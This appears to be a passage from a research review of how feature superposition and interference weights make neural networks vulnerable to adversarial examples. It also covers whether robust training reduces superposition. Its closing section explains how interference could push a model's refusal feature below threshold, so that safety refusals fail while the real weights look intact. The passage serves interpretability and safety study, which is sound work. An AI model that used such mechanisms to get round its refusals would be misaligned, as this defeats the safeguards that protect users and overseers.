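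Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition has this vulnerability. The altered predictions diverged from the originals by 0.83 when the adversary took 20 steps to search for a damaging combination, and by 25 when it took 160. Part of this is a fault that better training might correct, but the researchers argue against aiming for complete robustness. An adversary can exploit interference from circuits that have almost no influence on normal inputs, so a strict test would count all of those circuits as used. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring only enough robustness for the removals and inputs that researchers expect to study, but they do not yet know how much that is.

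## When interference changes what a network does

A weight that only adds noise on ordinary inputs is still part of the network's computation. Bushnaq and colleagues' adversary made small, normally irrelevant effects matter by choosing which subcomponents to remove. An unusual input can make such effects matter without any change to the weights. Researchers have studied this mainly through adversarial examples, which are inputs that the network misclassifies after a change too slight to mislead a person.

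### How small changes add up

Suppose a layer with three dimensions represents five features. The target feature has the direction (1, 0, 0), and four unrelated features have the directions

$$(0.2,\,0.98,\,0),\quad(0.2,\,-0.98,\,0),\quad(0.2,\,0,\,0.98),\quad(0.2,\,0,\,-0.98).$$

The network reads each feature along its own direction, subtracts 0.1 and applies a ReLU. If one unrelated feature is active at 0.4, it adds 0.08 to the target's reading, and the subtraction removes that interference. If all four unrelated features are active at 0.4, their second and third coordinates cancel, and h is (0.32, 0, 0). The network outputs 0.22 for the target, which is absent, and zero for the four features that are present. A better decoder would not help, because h is the same as if the target alone were active at 0.32.

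If the features are independent and each is active on 1% of inputs, all four are active together on one input in 100 million. Training therefore does little to prevent this error, but someone who chooses the input can cause it every time.

With more overlapping features, each change can be much smaller. Suppose n directions of length 1 form a tight frame in m dimensions. The squares of the target feature's overlaps with all n features, including itself, add up to n/m. If the features can change in either direction, a change of total length ε, spread in proportion to these overlaps, moves the target's reading by ε√(n/m). Without overlap, it would move the reading by only ε. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, a change of length 0.16 moves the reading by 0.5. The target's own value changes by 0.05 and a typical unrelated feature's value by about 0.0015, so interference accounts for nine-tenths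 of the effect.

In a deep network, false activations in one layer become inputs to the next. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that errors can therefore accumulate from layer to layer.

### Vulnerability in the reconstruction network

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in their reconstruction network. They measured the most damage that changing an input by up to a tenth of the average input's length could do to the output. This vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. More training data would not necessarily remove it, since superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited sparse data. But the researchers hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because there are convincing explanations that do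 not involve it.

Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions, training 30 networks with p between 1 and 0.1. When they chose the changes by the original method, vulnerability and features per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99. When they used a more conventional gradient-based method, vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a marked dip where the features formed opposite pairs. They could not explain the dip, but it suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

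In both experiments, the researchers varied how often features occur, which changes the data as well as the amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should weaken the trend, because rarer features leave fewer ReLUs active and so give an attacker fewer ways to affect the output. This is plausible, but a cleaner test would change the overlaps and keep the data the same.

### A classifier with known directions

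Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a small classifier whose width they could change directly. Each input contains evidence for n classes, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence. The network compresses the input linearly into m dimensions and then computes one score per class. Because the rule for the correct class is known, the researchers could check that a changed input still belonged to its original class.

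In a linear network, one can calculate which small input change most raises the score of class b relative to class a. Each input should change in proportion to how much its direction overlaps with the difference between the two classes' reading vectors. If all directions are perpendicular, only the evidence for a and b needs to change, but with superposition, evidence for unrelated classes changes too. Successful attacks found by a standard search had average cosine similarities to the calculated change of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random changes had a similarity of about zero.

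This match does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability, since the formula applies to any linear classifier of this kind. Three other experiments are more informative:

- With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attempts succeeded.
- With a fixed number of dimensions, adding classes made the network less robust.
- When the researchers forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks on the other classes left that class's evidence unchanged.

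Superposition is therefore enough to create adversarial examples in this setting. Shi and colleagues point out that the first of these experiments changes the width relative to the number of classes. It does not compare perpendicular and overlapping directions at a fixed width. That comparison would be impossible with more classes than dimensions, because the directions could not all be perpendicular.

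Results from the classifier also suggest why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Two networks whose directions overlap in the same way are vulnerable to the same changes to their inputs. When the inputs were independent, different training runs produced different arrangements, and 5% of successful attacks transferred between them. The rate rose to 33% when classes occurred together in pairs. When the classes formed a cycle in which neighbors often occurred together, nearly all runs produced the same arrangement, and 98% of successful attacks transferred.

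### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers to classify images, with a narrow layer before the class scores. For each successful attack, they compared its effect on the scores of the other classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. They left out the original class and the target class because those two would match in any case. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

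| Dimensions before the scores | Accuracy on normal images | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation of expected and actual effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation rose from 0.34 with 100 dimensions to 0.61 with 20. Heavier weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer. It cut the number of dimensions holding 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

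Part of this pattern probably comes from the measurement. All class scores are linear functions of the narrow layer, so an attack that moves the activations towards one class must also change the scores of classes with overlapping directions. When the layer has two dimensions, the activations can move in few other ways. The correlations describe which errors an attack causes, but reveal little about how easy it is to cause one. Shi and colleagues report that robustness to attacks stayed low and roughly flat as the narrow layer changed. Even classifiers with a dimension for every class were easy to fool, perhaps because of superposition in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

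### Does robust training reduce superposition?

Adversarial training adds altered inputs to the training data so that a network learns to resist attacks. If superposition makes networks vulnerable, this training might reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that it did so in their toy networks, but removing superposition completely required altering inputs by as much as 80% of their length. In Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, changes of 10% were enough to lower the number of features per dimension at the same p. In one comparison, average interference between features was about twice as high in the network with ordinary training as in the robust one. Some robust networks were also less vulnerable than their amount of superposition would predict.

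Gorton and Lewis looked for the same effect in ResNet18, an image classifier, using versions that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. Because the classifier's true features are unknown, they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. With the same number of active latents, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions better. They take this as a sign of less superposition and know of no other explanation. But a robust classifier may ignore fine detail in its inputs, which could make its activations easier to reconstruct whether or not its features overlap less. Korznikov and colleagues also showed that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features.

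In the last group of layers, a strong attack raised the average number of active latents from 126 on normal images to 351, while a weaker attack barely changed it. The increase is consistent with the attack activating many interfering features. It could also occur if the attack pushed activations outside the range on which the autoencoder was trained, so that the autoencoder needed more latents to describe them.

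Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a different answer with another measure. They calculated each latent's share q<sub>i</sub> of an autoencoder's total activation and defined the effective number of features as

$$F=e^{-\sum_i q_i\ln q_i}.$$

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy networks, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights.

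They then applied adversarial training to several kinds of image classifier and found that F could rise or fall:

- With two classes, F rose to as much as twice its original value. With ten classes, it fell by up to 60%.
- In networks with one hidden layer, F fell when the layer had 8 units and rose when it had 512, even with ten classes.
- In ResNet-18, F fell by up to half in early layers and rose up to fourfold in deep ones. The rise disappeared when the researchers made the network a quarter as wide.

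Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features to a network with spare capacity but reduces the number of features when the task is demanding and capacity is small. In several cases that don't fit this account, mild adversarial training raised F and stronger training lowered it, and the researchers could not explain why.

These results contradict the prediction that robust training always reduces superposition, but the proposed mechanism is still possible. F measures how evenly a network uses its latents, not the angles between their directions, so a network could add features and arrange them to interfere less. The conflict with Gorton and Lewis may also come from the studies' different measures, because activations can be easier to reconstruct even when they are spread over more latents. Bereska and colleagues varied the training and measured F, but did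 not vary superposition directly to see how robustness changed, so they do not claim to have established how one affects the other.

A third possibility is that adversarial training reduces superposition only as a side effect of removing non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that classifiers rely on such features, which are useful patterns that small changes to the input can destroy. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, built the distinction between robust and non-robust features into a toy network with 100 features in 20 dimensions, multiplying the values of 30 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. Adversarial training always made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features when p was between 0.10 and 0.22. Ordinary training kept all 100 when p was 0.12 or below.

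This outcome is unsurprising given the sizes of the features. The attacks could change an input by a tenth of its average length, or about 1 in this data, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. An attack could therefore easily overwhelm a weak feature even if the feature had its own dimension. Elimadi also limited the experiment to values of p at which adversarial training had a clear effect. Superposition did not disappear, since the 30 remaining features still outnumber the 20 dimensions. Elimadi presents the result as an explanation of Gorton and Lewis's finding, but it also weakens their causal argument. If robust training removes features because they are fragile, a drop in superposition is poor evidence that superposition caused the vulnerability.

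### Can a study of alignment ignore interference?

Olah and colleagues suggest that whether interference weights matter for safety may depend on the researcher's goal. Research on adversarial examples has to include them. But Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that research on alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, can leave them out, or at least that they matter much less there than real weights. They are not fully convinced of this. Because separating out every interference weight exactly is impractical, they add that the answer may determine whether researchers can analyze a whole model through its weights at all.

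The argument for ignoring interference weights is that nothing in training organizes weights into a consistent behavior if they do not help the model predict. A model that pursued a harmful aim across many situations would need connections that work reliably, and training would probably have strengthened those. Turner, Wu and Batson's measurements fit this view, because the most effective weights in their small model were all helpful.

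The argument against ignoring interference is that people use models on inputs unlike the training data, and some deliberately look for inputs that cause failures. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests when a certain feature exceeds a threshold. Interference from many unrelated features could push that feature below the threshold even though every real connection is intact. A study of the real weights alone could correctly describe how the model learned to refuse but miss this failure, so it could not guarantee that the model refuses every dangerous request.

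Researchers could also mistake a real connection for interference if it rarely matters. Suppose a connection changes the loss by 1 on one token in a million. Its average effect is 0.000001, a hundredth of the threshold that Olah and colleagues used for real weights in their toy experiments. A mechanism that makes a model behave differently in one rare situation could have an average effect this small, and alignment researchers would most need to find this kind of mechanism. Testing the weights on examples of that situation would reveal it, but only if researchers already knew which situation to test.
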